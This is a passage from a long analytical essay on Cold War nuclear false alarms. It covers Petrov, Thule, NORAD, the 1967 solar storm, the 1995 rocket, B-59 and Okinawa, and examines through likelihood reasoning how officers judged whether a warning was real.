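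The lack of radar evidence was not a good reason to judge the warning false when Petrov made his call. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet ground radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning, against about 30 from the satellites, so missiles would have taken some 15 minutes to come into the radars' view. Lebedev also puts the satellites' lead at 15 minutes. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL writes that radars were failing to corroborate the launches "even minutes later", and Russia Matters and Korducki also list the lack of radar evidence among Petrov's grounds. But five minutes after a launch, the radars would have shown nothing whether the attack was real or not. The likelihood ratio of this evidence was therefore 1, and it should not have changed anyone's mind. It became informative about ten minutes after his call, when it could confirm what he had already reported.

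According to PIR Center, the main warning centre's other way of checking an alarm would have been the over-the-horizon radars, which could in principle have detected a launch sooner. But Podvig says these radars mattered little, and Petrov does not mention them in any of these interviews.

A mix-up over words is a more likely explanation. The BBC calls the people at the monitors "satellite radar operators", and Libak writes that "the radar" sent no visual confirmation when she describes the missing trail on the screens. Some statements that radar detected nothing may therefore have begun as statements about these operators, whose evidence did arrive in time. The Associated Press interview does not fit this explanation, since its reporter clearly means ground radar and notes that it detects missiles only well after launch. By 2015 Petrov had known for 32 years that the radars had detected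 nothing, and he may have misremembered knowing this when he made his decision.

The accounts also differ on how fast he was. Votintsev said that Petrov informed the command posts "literally within a minute", and Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called after two. Either would be a short time for five launches, 30 checks and a conversation with the operators. Libak describes two telephone exchanges, an outburst and then a report, and the shorter times may refer to the outburst. Longer figures, such as the ten minutes in Russia Matters, refer to the time Petrov had to decide. The BBC gives a wait of 23 minutes, but Petrov described a 15-minute wait to Knight Ridder, which is about how long radar would have needed to show whether missiles were coming.

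### Memories fifteen to thirty years old

Votintsev first made the incident public in the early 1990s, and his account confirms that there was an alarm, that it was false, and that Petrov quickly reported it as false. The evidence for Petrov's reasons comes almost entirely from his own memory. The duty log would have been the best record of them, but he did not fill it in at the time because he had the intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other. The investigators reprimanded him for this. He then kept silent for ten years, and the interviews date from 16 to 32 years after the alarm.

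Some details in these accounts cannot be right. In Libak's article, Petrov sees a light blink at a base on the American east coast, but the Minuteman fields were far inland. He also told her that shortly before midnight he had noticed the line between day and night running down the middle of the United States, and that he thought it might have confused the satellite. Midnight in Moscow was four in the afternoon in Washington, so the whole mainland was in daylight. Either error may have come from translation.

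Petrov's account of the 30 checks changed over the years. In 2004 he told Moscow News that everything he tested came back correct, which was part of what made the warning so frightening. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* also reports that more than 30 checks confirmed the attack. But in 2013 he told the BBC that the clean result had made him suspicious. He may have been both frightened and suspicious that night. Of his reasons for doubting the alarm, though, this is the one most likely to have been influenced by hindsight, since it makes more sense to someone who already knows that the alarm was false.

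Petrov's distrust of the system raises a similar problem, because he gave every interview knowing that the inquiry had found many faults in Oko. He also told Time that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, which sounds like confidence. But Vasily Lata, a retired general who is critical of the Petrov story, supported his doubts by telling PIR Center that the satellites were still in trial operation and that the officers on duty had no experience of such an event. King's Collections' catalogue entry *Interview with Stanislav Petrov* (2007) lists a 55-page transcript that covers the system's difficulty in telling light spots, satellites and missiles apart.

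PIR Center takes the inconsistencies in Petrov's accounts as a sign that he embellished. It objects that in some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use the operators' information, and in others that their information helped him decide. These statements are compatible, because an officer can be influenced by evidence that his instructions tell him to disregard. Petrov made both statements in the BBC interview.

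The objection about a red button is better founded. Lebedev writes that Petrov was instructed to press a button marked "START" and launch a counterattack, but no officer at Serpukhov-15 could have launched one. Petrov told a Russian newspaper that there was a button under a sealed cap but that its wires led nowhere, while Lata says there was never a button. Part of the confusion probably comes from the Russian word *start*, which means the launch of a rocket. English speakers could easily mistake a panel reporting an American launch for a button that starts a war.

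PIR Center also claims that the army discharged Petrov for talking about the incident without permission. That is hard to believe, because he left in 1984 and PIR Center itself says Votintsev first mentioned the incident publicly in 1993. Petrov said he left to care for his sick wife.

Petrov attributed his doubts about the computer to his civilian education. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team who had one, that the others were professional soldiers "taught to give and obey orders", and that one of them would have raised the alarm in his place. Knight Ridder's reporter describes him as a military engineer trained in Kiev, so his engineering training may have mattered more than any civilian background. Career soldiers could doubt a machine too, as staff at nearly all the missile command centres did when they dismissed the mistaken alert order of the mid-1970s. In 2004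 Petrov had been less sure, and told Libak that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently.

Petrov's experience writing the instructions probably mattered more than his schooling. An officer who had only memorised them might have taken 30 passed checks as proof of an attack. Petrov worked on the system's software every day, so he knew how it produced its results. He told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike.

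## An attack that made no strategic sense

The reason Petrov gave most often, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, depends on what he thought an attacker would want. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A country that strikes first with nuclear weapons wants to disarm its victim, because the victim will fire back with whatever survives.
2. Disarming a nuclear power takes hundreds of warheads. The Soviet Union had more than a thousand missile silos in 1983, and submarines at sea as well.
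3. The warning shows five missiles.
4. The warning is therefore probably false.

Only step 3 came from the satellites. The rest came from Petrov's beliefs about the United States, and the argument works only if real attacks are much less likely than false alarms to look small. Suppose, for illustration, that one real attack in 50 would open with five missiles or fewer, and that half of all false alarms show that few. The likelihood ratio is then 0.02 divided by 0.5, or 0.04, and an officer who had thought an attack as likely as not should now see about a 4 per cent chance of one. But if one real attack in five would open this way, the ratio is 0.4, and the same officer should see about a 29 per cent chance.

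Nobody can count real attacks to find the right figure, so the officer has to rely on three premises:

- The attacker is rational and will not provoke retaliation for nothing. An accidental launch, or one by a rogue crew, breaks this premise, and either would probably involve only a few missiles.
- The defender knows the attacker's aims. An enemy might want to kill the country's leaders, blind its radars or frighten it into backing down, and none of these takes hundreds of warheads. Chatham House points out that nobody in Moscow could wholly rule out a limited American first strike in September 1983.
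- The defender knows the attacker's war plan. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles because his training had taught him to, but Soviet officers could only infer the American plan from outside.

Even if the attacker is not rational, the victim has a good reason to wait, because five missiles cannot disarm a country with a thousand silos. If the launch was an accident, step 4 is wrong and the warning is true, but the victim can still retaliate an hour later. This second argument is stronger than the first because it does not depend on guessing the enemy's intentions. It is weakest when the attack targets the few people who can order retaliation.

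The cue also fails when a false alarm looks like a sensible attack. When simulated data filled NORAD's screens in November 1979, President Carter's national security adviser was told that 2,200 missiles were on their way, according to a memoir by Robert Gates excerpted in the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). An officer would have found nothing odd in that number.

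### The moon over Thule

The official records suggest that officers had a different reason for rejecting the Thule alarm of 5 October 1960 than the one popular accounts often give, which treat it as an early example of officers rejecting a warning because it made no political sense.

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the US Air Defense Command, describes four fixed radars at the Thule station, each with a reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each radar sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer could use these crossings to work out the missile's path and predict where it would land to within about 300 miles. *BMEWS*, a memoir by a radar technician at Thule, describes how the predicted impact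 area appeared at NORAD as an ellipse on a map of North America.

The station had been in service for only a few days and lacked a tracking radar, which would have followed individual objects and reduced false alarms. The Air Force had left tracking radars out of the first phase to save money, and construction of one at Thule began only that month.

On 5 October the moon rose into the lower fan. A radar measures distance by the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the radar's intended range, takes about 0.03 seconds to return, but the echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, so the equipment matched the late echoes to recent pulses and treated them as coming from something much closer. NORAD's alarm went to level five, the highest on its scale.

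Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of impact followed. The moon took another 20 minutes to reach the upper fan, and by then a real missile might already have landed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a 1975 study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same explanation and adds that Strategic Air Command also judged the alarm false. Engineers then changed the system to keep lunar echoes out of the computer.

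The documented reason, then, is that evidence a real attack would have produced did not arrive. Neither official account mentions Soviet intentions.

### Khrushchev in New York

The political reason comes from a story about Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who was in New York that day for the United Nations General Assembly. The story was in print by 23 November 1961, when Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, carried an English-language essay against civil defence. According to the essayist, Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian officer in charge of NORAD that day, asked, "Where is Khrushchev?" An American officer replied that Khrushchev was in New York City, and it seemed inconceivable that the Soviet Union would attack with him there. The essayist called this "one reason" the United States had not retaliated.

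This version appeared within fourteen months of the alarm and named a senior officer who could have denied it. But the essayist gave no source, and the story supported the essay's argument that shelters make war more likely because a leader working from a blast shelter looks like one about to attack. Official historians might well leave out a remark made in a command post, so its absence from their accounts does not show that it was never made. Khrushchev's whereabouts are certain, and it is plausible that someone asked about them, but there is no good evidence that the answer settled whether the warning was false.

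If Slemon did ask where Khrushchev was, it was a good question, because a radar fault could not have affected the answer. Khrushchev's presence in New York was also better evidence than a count of missiles, since a Soviet government was unlikely to choose to attack while its leader was in the target country. But this reasoning assumes that Khrushchev controlled the missiles. His visit would have been little evidence against an accidental launch or a coup in Moscow.

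The claim that the computer reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty has weaker support. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), a Union of Concerned Scientists post written 55 years after the event, gives the figure without a source. Ray mentions only alarm level five, and Wainstein and colleagues mention no level of certainty. Somebody may have turned the top of a five-point scale into a percentage. Even if a computer did produce the number, it could only have measured how well the echoes matched the causes its designers had considered, which did not include the moon.

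Accounts also disagree about the size of the supposed attack. A newspaper article from the early 1960s, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, put it at one missile. Time, reviewing a television re-creation from the same period, put it at more than a hundred objects, and Commonplace Facts (2025), a popular history website, at nearly a thousand. If the largest figure were right, the attack would have been too large to make sense, since American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to have only about 100 intercontinental missiles by then.

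The mood in the command posts is also uncertain. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer who ran the BMEWS project, describes "a frantic flap" across the continent and bombers poised on runways. The National Security Archive writes that officers quickly understood the warning to be false. Wright acknowledges that accounts of the night range from calm to near panic.

### When one missile is enough

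The argument from small numbers is weakest against an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons themselves. A few warheads on the right buildings might be enough. Wainstein and colleagues worried about this in the American system of the 1960s, because they thought a small number of Soviet submarines could get close to the coast undetected and fire without warning at command centres, communications stations and bomber bases. Soviet leaders had the same fear about American missiles. According to the National Security Archive, this fear was a large part of the reason for Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could pass launch orders to Soviet missiles after the leaders were dead.

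An attacker might also use a single missile to knock out the victim's radars and communications shortly before the main salvo. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can disable electronics over a wide area.

This possibility explains why even a single rocket worried Russian officers on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian rockets and flew higher. To the radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, it resembled a Trident II, the missile that American submarines carry. Chatham House reports that the Russians considered whether it was a pulse attack meant to blind their radars or an attack on the Kola Peninsula, where they based nuclear submarines.

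The Russians considered whether one missile fitted any plan they could imagine, and it did, although by Petrov's reasoning it should have been even easier to dismiss than five. A lone missile is improbable in an attempt to destroy a thousand silos but is what an officer should expect at the start of a blinding attack, so the likelihood ratio depends less on the number of missiles than on which war plan the officer has in mind. The place of launch also matters, since the seas near Norway are a natural firing position for submarines, while Petrov's five missiles seemed to come from silos in the American interior.

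Good relations did not prevent the alarm either. Russia and the United States had stopped aiming their missiles at each other the year before, and Norway had sent its neighbours a letter on 21 December giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The letter never reached the radar crew. Some writers blame the Russian Foreign Ministry, while the American senator Pat Roberts said it got lost in the mail.

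How far the alarm went is unclear. According to many accounts, President Yeltsin opened the Cheget, the briefcase that connects the Russian leader to the nuclear command system, within minutes. Chatham House questions whether the timing is certain, and notes that in one version officials staged the scene the next day so that Yeltsin could show off the readiness of his forces. Few Russian documents are public, so what the officers feared is also less certain than the fact that they misidentified the rocket.

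### The radar warning at Pearl Harbor

American officers in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 had a harmless explanation, but it was false, whereas the Russians in 1995 lacked one that was true.

Two privates, George Elliott and Joseph Lockard, were operating a mobile radar that morning, mainly for practice. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that the screen showed more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away, the largest group Lockard had ever seen on it. Lockard checked the equipment for faults and found none. The privates reported the contact to headquarters, which told them the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. Japan attacked with 353 aircraft that morning.

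The explanation was reasonable, because a flight of B-17s really was due from California. But only a dozen were coming, and the radar had picked up more than four times as many aircraft. An innocent explanation is useful only if it also predicts the details of the signal, and nobody seems to have compared the numbers.

Petrov had no innocent explanation for the warning, since nobody yet knew that sunlight on clouds had caused it, but he had specific reasons to think that a real attack would look different. The officers in Hawaii had an innocent explanation but no such reasons, and relied mainly on expecting another ordinary Sunday, although Washington had sent commanders there a war warning ten days earlier.

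American planners took the failure seriously. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a history of the air-defence computer systems of the early Cold War, opens with a chapter on the radar site, Opana Point. The next chapter is titled "Atomic Pearl Harbor".

### An attacker who knows how officers reason

An enemy, unlike a natural phenomenon such as moonrise, can adapt to what officers believe. Petrov's reasoning has been public since the 1990s, and an attacker who knows that the other side dismisses small or senseless attacks can make a real one look that way. In the illustration above, this would raise the share of real attacks that open with five missiles or fewer. If that share reached one half, the same as for false alarms, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the number of missiles would not help the officer tell a real attack from a false alarm.

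NORAD's officers were thinking about such tricks by the early 1960s. The television programme that Time reviewed opened with one of their hypothetical problems, in which the Soviet Union fires one missile at Detroit, then telephones President Kennedy, apologises profusely and says that somebody pressed the wrong button. The officers had to decide what to advise the president. An accident and a trick would look identical on radar, and the apology would be the same in both cases.

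Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, make the modern case in the War on the Rocks article. They argue that American warning crews do not believe in a surprise first strike and look for harmless explanations when the instruments suggest one. An enemy could exploit that habit, for example by persuading the crews that a large high-altitude explosion was a meteorite. It could also stage a series of false alarms beforehand, so that officers who had embarrassed themselves once would hesitate to declare an emergency again. Cyberattacks could add to the confusion by locking legitimate users out of the command system.

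Nuño and Standley trace the disbelief partly to training. Staff write war exercises months ahead, and in their scenarios a political quarrel worsens, commanders raise the alert level, and the missiles come last. Crews who have rehearsed only this sequence may come to believe that war always follows a slow build-up. Nuño and Standley want commanders to hold surprise exercises in which a team playing the enemy combines cyberattacks, false information and a simulated strike.

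Their evidence is mostly indirect. They cite a 2007 flight in which an Air Force crew unknowingly carried six nuclear weapons across the country, and a scandal over missile officers who cheated in tests. These episodes show carelessness rather than a disbelief in surprise attacks. The central claim rests on their own observation of crews, which deserves some weight because both worked in the field, but they offer no measurements. Their best case is Pearl Harbor, where the headquarters had no experience of handling radar reports in war.

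Wainstein and colleagues had already answered part of the argument in 1975. They accepted that an enemy could deceive BMEWS, black it out or attack it, but pointed out that the defenders could treat any such interference as a sign of attack. Tampering could therefore give away the surprise it was meant to protect. This reasoning works against jamming and blackouts, which crews notice, but is less help against a plausible story about a meteorite.

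The arithmetic of a disarming strike also favours the defender, because an opening salvo small enough to look senseless leaves most of the victim's weapons intact. Infrared satellites will detect the hundreds of missiles that must follow, and an officer who dismissed the first five can change his mind. The attacker gains only the time between the two salvoes, unless the first missiles hit the leaders or blind the sensors, as the Russians feared in 1995.

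Deterrence does not depend on land-based missiles alone. Wright notes that the United States also has a secure force of missiles on submarines, and argues that it should take its land-based missiles off high alert. It would then not have to decide within minutes whether to launch them, and a duty officer's mistake, whether accepting a false warning or dismissing a real one, would matter less. Nuño and Standley also accept that warning crews can make mistakes, but they support keeping part of the force ready to launch promptly because they think this makes a surprise attack less tempting.

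The disagreement is partly about which error is more likely. Every warning so far has been false, which supports Wright's view, but an enemy planning a surprise attack would count on crews expecting another false alarm. Training crews to believe in sudden attacks would help them recognise a real one faster, but would also make them quicker to believe a false warning, such as one caused by a reflection from a cloud.

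An officer can reduce the risk of deception by reporting the reasoning along with the conclusion. "Five missiles, too few for a disarming strike, nothing visible on the monitors" gives a superior more information than "false alarm", and lets the superior reconsider if a sixth missile appears or communications with the capital fail.

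## Sensors that disagree and confirmation that never comes

Besides asking whether an attack made sense, officers who rejected a warning usually relied on the absence of other signs of attack, such as a screen staying blank or nobody feeling an explosion. Two of the four cues, disagreement between sensors and missing confirmation, are of this kind. Officers can mistake either for evidence of a false alarm when it is not. A blank radar screen does not count against a satellite warning if the radar faces the wrong way, and the lack of an explosion does not count if the missiles are not due to land for another twenty minutes.

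### When silence starts to count

A missing sign is evidence against an attack only after the time when a real attack would have produced it. The table gives these times, approximately, for a Soviet attack on the United States around 1980. It combines the order of detection in Hart and Goldwater's report with the warning times in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

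| Sign | Due after launch | Missiles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | 1 to 3 minutes | From land and sea |
| Submarine-warning radars such as Pave Paws | Within minutes | From submarines |
| BMEWS | About 15 minutes | From Soviet territory |
| Impact | About 30 minutes from land, less from the sea | All |

Suppose, for illustration, that BMEWS would detect 95 per cent of real land-based attacks by the sixteenth minute after a reported launch. At five minutes, a blank screen is as uninformative as the lack of Soviet radar detections was when Petrov made his call. In the sixteenth minute, a blank screen has a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the attack is real and is almost certain if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.05 and the odds of an attack fall to about a twentieth of what they were.

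How long an officer must wait to check a warning therefore depends on which sensor gives it. If satellites report an attack, he must wait until the radars should have detected it too before he can treat a lack of radar detections as evidence of a false alarm. If the only report comes from a sensor that detects missiles later in flight, he can immediately treat the lack of earlier detections as evidence. This is why Odom thought an attack so unlikely in June 1978, when only the PARCS radar reported one.

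The officer also needs a launch time to work out when further signs of an attack should appear. A launch report gives one, but jamming, a strange explosion or an unexpected order does not.

### Blank sensors behind a full display

Command posts dismissed the alarm of 3 June 1980 within minutes, and Hart and Goldwater give three reasons. First, the sensors had detected nothing, although the display of data from NORAD showed missiles. Second, the display did not follow the logical pattern expected of a real attack. A Pentagon paper published by the National Security Archive mentions sudden counts such as 200 and 2,000. Third, different command posts had received different numbers, although all of them should have had the same data.

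The last two observations would not have helped in November 1979. The simulated attack that entered NORAD's computers was coherent because somebody had designed it to look real, and it appeared on the screens at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time. All three command posts saw the same attack because one computer was feeding them. Only the sensors revealed the error. Robert Gates writes in his memoir that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told him he had been a minute from telephoning President Carter when Odom called to say that other warning systems were reporting no launches.

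In both alarms the sensor data contradicted the computer that was supposed to be passing them on. Similarly, Petrov's operators could not find in the satellite picture the missiles that the computer had counted. Such a disagreement is easy to interpret, because the computer's summary cannot be right if the data behind it show nothing.

Disagreement between two separate sensors is harder to judge, since either may be wrong. If two independent sensors each detect 95 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is none, an alarm from one multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 and silence from the other divides them by 19. The officer is left with the odds he held before either reading, so the same pair of readings could reassure him in a quiet year and frighten him in a crisis.

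Hart and Goldwater had another worry about June 1980. The staff quickly recognised that the data was false, but there was some confusion while they looked for the source. The senators asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. An officer who has just seen false data on his screen has good reason to distrust what appears next.

### One sun and three radars

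Agreement between sensors is much weaker evidence when one event can disturb them all. On 23 May 1967 the BMEWS radars in Alaska, Greenland and Yorkshire seemed to be jammed at the same time. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, is the fullest account. Several of them are retired Air Force officers, and some were present or took part in the analysis afterwards.

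The cause was the sun, where a large group of sunspots produced three flares that day. One of them sent out the strongest burst of radio noise recorded until then at some frequencies. No observatory was measuring the sun at 440 megahertz, where the radars worked, but the readings at neighbouring frequencies were so high that Knipp and colleagues think it virtually certain that the noise there was extreme too. The sun hardly sets in the far north in late May, and it stood low in the sky within view of all three sites. The radar at Thule was particularly well aligned with it.

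American commanders regarded full-scale jamming of their warning sensors as a potential act of war, and the Air Force prepared bombers for takeoff. The alarm shows a weakness in Wainstein and colleagues' idea that interference with BMEWS would itself reveal an attack, because anyone who relied on that idea would mistake the effects of a solar flare for enemy jamming.

Suppose that natural interference blots out any given radar site on one day in 100, and that Soviet jamming would certainly blot out all three. Interference at one site then has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the sites were independent, interference at all three would have a ratio of 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. But if half of the natural interference comes from the sun and reaches every site at once, all three will be blotted out together on one day in 200 without any jamming. The ratio is then only 200, so the second and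 third radars together only double the ratio from the first. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or natural event disrupts several sensors or channels at once.

NORAD needed someone who was observing the sun itself, because a fourth radar would have faced the same sun. It had a small Air Force unit that did this. The unit had started in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and by 1967 it worked inside Cheyenne Mountain, near the people who had to decide. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, Captain Lee Snyder had said at that morning's briefing that the sunspots might disturb communications. Because he said this before the radars failed, the explanation carried more weight than one offered afterwards. If it was right, the noise should have begun with the flares and affected radars that had the sun in view.

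Accounts differ on how long this took. National Geographic reports that the forecasters recognised a natural cause after about ten minutes, while EARTH Magazine reports that commanders were confident of this within an hour. Both may be right, because the forecasters still had to persuade the commanders.

It is less clear how close this came to war. When it announced the research, the University of Colorado Boulder (2016) wrote that the United States had avoided "a potential nuclear weapon exchange". Knipp and colleagues conclude more modestly in the paper that bombers were in position to take off but stayed on the ground. Their evidence is an Air Force source from 1995 that mentions a "near incident" without describing it, their own memories, and tributes to the unit's commander after his death in 2015.

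They also explain why a take-off would have mattered. Strategic Air Command reached its bombers mainly by high-frequency radio, which the same solar storm disrupted, and the crews had orders to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall. The storm that caused the false alarm could therefore also have prevented commanders from recalling the bombers.

Solar noise can produce false targets on a radar as well as blind it. After a flare in July 2002, an American radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had shown several incoming targets that did not exist. The sun has caused misleading readings from both kinds of sensor on which dual phenomenology depends, radars in 1967 and 2002 and infrared satellites in 1983. The mechanisms and days were different, so the rule still gives good protection against solar interference, but the two kinds of sensor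 are less independent than their physics suggests.

### Tampa at 9:02

Some warnings can be checked by waiting for the impact they predict. On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a nuclear attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. No detonation followed, and NORAD dismissed the warning. *Attack on Tampa*, a short account from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, explains that the operators had been playing a simulation tape when a satellite appeared on their instruments.

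The satellite was real, so a simulated missile and a real object had appeared together, and each made the other more believable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that a similar coincidence, a Soviet missile test during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, could have made those alarms far more dangerous. The target in the Moorestown alarm was also plausible. Tampa is close to Cuba, where the United States had found Soviet missiles two weeks earlier, so a strike on Florida was among the things officers feared most that morning.

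The only remaining check was to wait for the predicted time of impact. The prediction was so exact that the absence of an explosion by 9:03 was almost conclusive, provided that NORAD could still find out whether Tampa had been hit. But an officer who waits for the impact can no longer act before it. Waiting is reasonable for a single missile, or for the five in Petrov's alarm. If an alarm showed hundreds, supporters of launch on warning would say that the officer had waited too long.

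### Explosions around B-59

The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had no predicted time of impact to wait for. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers and aircraft were trying to force it to the surface.

The US Navy meant its explosions as signals. Its procedure was to drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", after which a submarine should surface heading east (National Security Archive, 2012). The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. The Norwegian letter about the 1995 research rocket also failed to reach the people who needed it. John Peterson, an American naval officer who took part in the hunt, later acknowledged that the explosions might have sounded very different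 to the submarine crews.

One of those men was Vadim Orlov, who led a team on board that intercepted American radio traffic. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* compares the explosions right beside the hull to sitting in a metal barrel while someone struck it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the heat and bad air. After about four hours there was a stronger explosion. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had been unable to reach the General Staff, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it for battle, and shouted that the war might already have started up there. He then calmed down, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

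Other accounts place the crisis after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive reports an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines. In his version, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, saw searchlights and gunfire, took them for an attack, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer responsible for the torpedo.

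Arkhipov gave a third version at a Moscow conference in 1997. *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis* does not mention a nuclear torpedo or any part he played in restraining the captain. Arkhipov describes aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, dazzling the men with searchlights and firing more than 300 shells. The captain's instructions allowed him to use conventional weapons if the submarine was attacked, so he had to decide whether this counted as an attack. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the boat. Eleven more passes followed, but they worried the crew less.

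These accounts disagree about where and when Savitsky gave his order, and none of the people the Archive cites for it, including Ketov, witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but he had a reason to leave things out. He was angry about a newspaper article based on Orlov's story, which he considered an attempt to defame the navy. A draft report that the commanders prepared in December 1962 also mentions no incident on B-59. The Archive takes this as a sign that they meant to keep it secret, but the report would look the same if no incident had occurred. American deck logs confirm the practice charges and the surfacing, but not what anyone said aboard B-59.

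Popular versions, such as *5 Cold War Close Calls*, include a rule that all three senior officers had to approve a nuclear launch. Neither Orlov nor Arkhipov mentions such a rule, and in Orlov's account Savitsky consults the other two and then decides himself. Orlov's and Ketov's accounts both make Arkhipov's influence plausible, but the claim that his single vote prevented a nuclear war goes beyond what the participants described.

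The captain's reasoning is easier to assess than the sequence of events. He took his failure to reach Moscow as a hint that war had begun. But a submerged submarine with a failing battery would be out of contact whether or not war had begun, so the silence was almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio was close to 1). Arkhipov says that communications with headquarters were unreliable throughout, and that the crews followed events through snatches of American public radio.

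The crew had better evidence close by. The 14 ships that Orlov's sonar operators counted around them had four hours to sink a slow, exhausted submarine and did not. After it surfaced, an aircraft fired hundreds of shells from very close range without hitting it. In both cases, the serious damage that would have confirmed an attack did not occur. None of the accounts describes Savitsky or Arkhipov reasoning this way under water, but Arkhipov's explanation of the gunfire comes close.

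Arkhipov also said that if the captain had ordered an emergency dive after the first burst, nobody would have wondered whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or around it. "That is war," he added. Because they stayed on the surface, the officers had time to notice that the shells were missing the submarine.

### The launch order on Okinawa

According to one witness, John Bordne, American missile crews on Okinawa received an order to launch a few hours before B-59 surfaced. Bordne was an airman who maintained nuclear-armed Mace B cruise missiles. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota and Rabson, 2015) includes the account he gave to the journalist Masakatsu Ota. He gave a longer one to Tovish (2015), published in *The Okinawa Missiles of October*.

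Bordne said that before dawn on 28 October, when it was still the afternoon of the 27th in the Caribbean, a major at the operations centre radioed the usual time check and weather report, followed by a string of code. The code normally did not match the crew's own, but this time all three parts did, which made it a valid launch order. His launch officer, Captain William Bassett, doubted it because the forces were at DEFCON 2, the second-highest of five readiness levels, and a launch order was supposed to come only at DEFCON 1.

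The men considered two explanations for the missing step. An enemy might have jammed the message that raised the level, or commanders under attack might have skipped it. But if Okinawa itself was under attack, they should already have felt an explosion, and each quiet minute made an attack there less likely. This reasoning was sound for Okinawa, but it did not apply to an attack on America or Europe, which the men would not have felt.

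Bassett then asked the operations centre to repeat the broadcast, pretending that it had come through badly. The repeat contained the same order, but this was weak corroboration because the same major was reading from the same material. Meanwhile, according to Bordne, a lieutenant whose missiles all had Russian targets was preparing to launch, and Bassett told another officer to send two armed men to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to do so without authorisation. Bassett then telephoned the major and told him either to raise the level to DEFCON 1 or to cancel the order, and the major cancelled it. A mistaken operator would have to check what he had sent before he could answer that demand, whereas he could repeat a code without thinking.

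Bordne also noticed that three of his crew's four missiles had targets outside Russia, and the men wondered why they should attack countries that had nothing to do with the crisis. This was weaker evidence than they thought, because the missiles had a range of about 1,400 miles, which from Okinawa covered Beijing, Hanoi and Pyongyang but little of the Soviet Union apart from the area around Vladivostok.

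Several veterans dispute the whole account. *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), a rebuttal written in January 2016, is by a missile technician who served with the same weapon in Germany and co-wrote a history of it. He had known Bordne's story for years but left it out of his book because he could not corroborate it. He could confirm DEFCON 2 only for Strategic Air Command and found no record that the Air Force in the Pacific ever went to that level. He adds that Mace missiles were on constant alert, so the DEFCON level had no bearing on whether crews could launch them. If he is right, the absence of DEFCON 1 was not a reason to doubt the launch order.

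Mindling also quotes Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa from 1965. Croce wrote that crews received no codes in the middle of a shift, had no launch keys and did not know their targets, but his memories are from three years after the events Bordne described. Joe Perkins, who ran an association of tactical missile veterans, and Travis Tritten, a reporter for Stars and Stripes, discussed the story in emails in December 2015 (Perkins and Tritten, 2015). Perkins had served with earlier versions of the weapon and recalled pouches and launch keys much like those Bordne described, but he had found no member of his association who believed the story. Tritten had heard from about six people who thought it false, some of whom had served in Bordne's squadron.

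Some details look wrong. In Tovish's version, Bassett had one of the launch bay doors opened slightly so that the crew could tip it open the rest of the way, by hand if necessary. Mindling replies that the doors weighed 100 tons and nobody could have moved them by hand. He also says the version he first heard did not include the episode with the armed men. He suspects that something unusual happened on that shift and that it grew in memory over half a century.

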